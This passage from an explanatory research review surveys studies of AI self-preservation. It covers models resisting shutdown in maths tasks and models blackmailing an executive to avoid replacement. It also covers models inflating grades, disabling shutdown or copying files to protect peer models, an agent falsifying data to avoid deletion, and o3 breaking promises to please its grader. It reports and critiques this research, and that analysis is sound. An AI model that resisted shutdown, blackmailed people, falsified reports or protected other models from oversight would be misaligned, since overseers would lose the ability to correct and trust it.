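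A model that mistakes a real shutdown notice for a puzzle resembles the parcel robot that wrongly believes its direct route is unreliable. One of the researchers compares the situation to an escape room where the maths is trivial and then there is a dramatic announcement that the next step will end the game. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is how to take that step without ending the game.

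Clear instructions can correct that mistake, but they also change what the model has been asked to do. The equivalent for the parcel robot would be repairing its world model and adding a large reward for being switched off at the same time. If it then stopped resisting, we couldn't tell which change was responsible. The condition in which shutdown comes after the task is more informative, because it is close to a usefulness test. Staying on no longer helps with the maths, and Gemini stopped resisting. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. If these models value their own operation for its own sake, they don't value it enough to disobey a simple instruction.

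### Is finishing the task an instrumental reason?

The DeepMind researchers conclude that the maths environment has too many confounders to provide good evidence of a drive to survive. They think the results point to a risk of accidents, in which a model does harm because its instructions were unclear, rather than to a model pursuing its own agenda.

Palisade mostly agrees about the cause. One of its researchers says that Palisade never attributed the behaviour to a general survival motive, and that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. But in Palisade's tests, telling models that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions didn't stop every model from resisting. The DeepMind researchers found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in DeepMind's environment than the prompts they had written themselves.

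Palisade's researcher also doubts how much it shows when a prompt stops shutdown resistance, because there are so many possible prompts that one can always find some that remove a particular behaviour. Prompts that produce a behaviour developers have trained against are harder to find, yet Palisade came across shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt.

Other critics of the DeepMind study object to its contrast between confused instructions and self-preservation. They argue that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will prevent a shutdown in order to finish a task. In their view, if the model stops resisting when given a sufficiently firm instruction, this shows only that its tendency to follow instructions is stronger for now. They add that developers could forbid shutdown resistance in the prompt but couldn't list every other harmful act that might help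 with a task.

In reply, one of the DeepMind researchers distinguishes narrow instrumental reasoning, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. If developers can set a model's goals in plain language, they can also set limits that override those goals. The critics answer that a model that worked out the value of staying on anew in each session would be about as dangerous as one that always valued it.

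Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues would side with the DeepMind researchers. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, they argue that much of the alarm in such studies comes from the cover story. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend dessert A but also tells it that dessert B is better, and the model wavers. Nobody would see this as a threat to humanity, but Summerfield and colleagues consider it formally equivalent to many findings about "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want.

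The comparison suggests a good control condition, but the two desserts conflict directly, whereas instructions to solve maths problems and to allow shutdown conflict only because a computer that is off can't submit answers. A model that resists for the sake of the maths must have made that connection. The critics are therefore right that the resistance is instrumental, at least in the episodes where the model resisted in order to finish. But a single set of maths problems can't show that it is convergent, and the models' obedience once they had finished is evidence against any claim stronger than the narrow version.

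### Blackmail without an assigned goal

If models resist shutdown only to complete a task, models with no task to complete shouldn't resist. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested sixteen models, each acting as an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that an executive was about to have it replaced and that he was having an affair. It could threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

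Anthropic varied whether the model faced replacement and whether it had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. In the version with both, the system prompt told it to serve American interests while the company was turning to a global strategy, and its successor would share the company's new aims. In the version with replacement alone, the model had no assigned goal and its successor had the same priorities. These are the blackmail rates for five of the models, from 100 samples each:

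| Model | Replacement and goal conflict | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

A successor with the same priorities is like the second robot, which delivers the parcel when the first is switched off. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved as if they valued survival only as a means to the goal, but Claude Opus 4 did not. In a control version with no threat and no conflict, no model used blackmail.

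The high rates in the last column still aren't clear evidence that some models value survival in itself. Some models wrote that the claim about the successor's priorities "cannot be verified", so survival may still have seemed useful to them. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must harm it. A few simply stated that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a mix of causes, including the models' distrust of the setup.

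The system prompt may also have given the model a motive. Wyatt Walls, whom thezvi quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, pointed to a test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line of the prompt, about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Such a line could make a model act as if it had goals to protect even when nobody had assigned it any.

Anthropic used a different scenario to test the opposite case, a goal conflict with no threat. The emails guaranteed that the model would not be shut down or restricted, and a rival company that claimed to share the model's goal asked for confidential blueprints. Every model leaked them at least some of the time, so harmful behaviour doesn't require a survival motive. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in this scenario, in effect a small goal sweep, and it leaked the blueprints under every goal,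 at rates from 2% to 84%. But leaking a document doesn't gain the model resources or help it avoid shutdown, so the sweep doesn't show that either of those is convergent.

When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it committed blackmail in 55.1% of the samples where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being evaluated. In the maths environment, by contrast, Gemini often mentioned a possible test when it didn't comply with the shutdown. Both patterns would make sense if the models were doing what they guessed the test rewarded, which would be refraining from blackmail for Claude and finding a way round the shutdown for Gemini. But these are only correlations, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what drives its actions.

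Another experiment, on an agent built from Gemini 3 Pro, varied what the agent could gain. The agent had to summarise cost-saving options for a user, and the most cost-effective option was to delete the agent. It falsified the data in 3% of runs, and in 59% when the researchers added a phrase from a commercial browser's prompt that encouraged it to act independently. With that phrase, the rate fell to 3% when the agent would be replaced instead of deleted, and to 7% when its analysis was only one input among many.

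That looks like instrumental behaviour, since the agent falsified data mainly when doing so could save it. But removing a single file-editing tool also cut the falsification rate from 59% to 7%, and removing all its tools brought the rate back up to 63%. A steady desire to survive probably wouldn't vary this much with the tools available.

### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested whether models would protect another model from shutdown. Each model had to grade a second model's work or manage the server that stored the second model, and doing the task honestly would lead to the second model's shutdown. All eight models sometimes prevented this by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown or copying the second model's files to safety. The prompts told them only about their past interactions with the second model and never asked them to protect it.

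Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts contained no language stressing the importance of completing a task, so such language can't explain this result, though it might explain the results of some earlier studies.

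The presence of a peer also affected self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it had a peer and 1% when it didn't. Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning that if it were shut down, its peer would lose a partner. If that was its real reason, its survival was a means of sparing its peer that loss, not of completing the assigned task.

Models protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones. Instrumental reasoning could explain this, because a good collaborator is useful, but so could something like loyalty or fairness. Experimenters could help separate these explanations by telling the model that it will never work with the peer again, so that the peer is no longer useful as a collaborator.

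A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, used a different control, which kept the history of collaboration but replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score. Across four models, the human received about as much protection as the AI. This counts against a loyalty specific to AI systems and fits a simpler explanation, that models are reluctant to harm a colleague. Kahn lists the explanations that the original researchers considered, which include an overgeneralised concept of harm, role-play, imitation of the training data and a genuine motive to preserve. Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour largely fits the explanation based on harm, since it often refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical.

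In the replication, more reasoning increased peer protection by Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. One might expect an increase in all three if models protected peers because they had worked out that it was useful. Results also varied by model in Palisade's tests, where allowing more reasoning more than doubled sabotage by o4-mini but made no noticeable difference to most other models.

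### Pleasing the grader

The designer of a parcel robot might reward battery charge directly. The nearest counterpart for a language model is training on tasks such as coding, where an automatic grader rewards finished work, for instance by running tests on it. A model that has learned to seek high scores from the grader therefore has a reason to finish its maths problems even after the user has said that shutdown matters more.

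One reader of Palisade's results tried to counter this with a prompt saying that the model would earn points for the task unless a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for shutting down. With this prompt, telling models that they would never run again did not noticeably increase resistance, although it had in Palisade's version. This suggests that imagined scores influence these models more than survival does, but the reader had tried many prompts and chosen the best one.

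A more careful test has to change what the model believes about the grader without changing what it believes users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this as follows:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style.
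2. They wrote a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of a model on each set. The documents described only what the grader and the users wanted, never how a model behaved.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

If R is the share of solutions in style f, the measure is

R(grader wants f, users don't) − R(users want f, grader doesn't)

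A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The parties' preferences have to conflict, because a model eager to please users would otherwise look like one eager to please the grader. This was a problem in early trials, where the documents described only one party's preference and models inferred that the others shared it. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognise that as a test and choose the answer they think the evaluator wants.

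To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target. But for the version trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attributed this to weak training of that version and to the original model already leaning towards the grader. A bias in the documents could also inflate a single measurement, but it couldn't easily explain a change between two stages of the same model's training.

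They found such a change in o3. They tested four versions saved during its reinforcement learning, without safety training, and the later versions sided with the grader more. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

They then made honesty the point of conflict. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

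| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In one late run, the model recalled that leadership treated broken promises as a failure, predicted that the grader would mark an unfinished task as failed, and broke its promise.

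This is good evidence that training can produce the habit that the grader explanation requires. The model studied was also an earlier version of one that often disabled Palisade's shutdown script. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the tests did not include shutdown. Researchers could use the same method to test shutdown by teaching one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task while the developers want compliance with shutdown, and teaching another copy the reverse.

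Even a large gap wouldn't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. The model might seek approval as an end in itself, or to avoid being modified, which would be self-preservation. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish the two.

### What a good study needs

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape-language researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and rarely asked how often such combinations would occur by chance. Careful counting later showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

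They ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs, include control conditions, say in advance what would count as evidence, and use words such as "pretend" and "want" sparingly. They also reject perfect obedience as a baseline, because a model that responds somewhat randomly will sometimes disobey by chance. The shutdown studies now do well at reporting how often the behaviour occurs, but their controls are more uneven. The DeepMind researchers removed the conflict between shutdown and the task, and the peer-preservation replication swapped the AI for a human. None of these studies ran the equivalent of the dessert test, in which the instructions would conflict in the same way but the model would have nothing at stake.

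Elaborate scenarios are another problem. Anthropic repeatedly revised its prompts to make two of its own models more likely to blackmail, and removed the harmless alternatives. Summerfield and colleagues argue that results from such scenarios are little evidence of how models would behave in less contrived ones. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), urges similar caution about its own rates, since a model may score low only because nobody searched for the scenario in which it would misbehave. It also notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

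Newer test suites are designed to address some of these criticisms. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko keep their tests of self-preservation and similar behaviour realistic and low-stakes, so that models have less reason to suspect an evaluation or act out a dramatic role. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies its conditions systematically and separately measures whether a model schemes unprompted and whether it can scheme when given guidance. It uses another language model to simulate the results of the agent's actions, which keeps conditions similar for every model tested, but the agent then acts in a world that the second model invents during the test.
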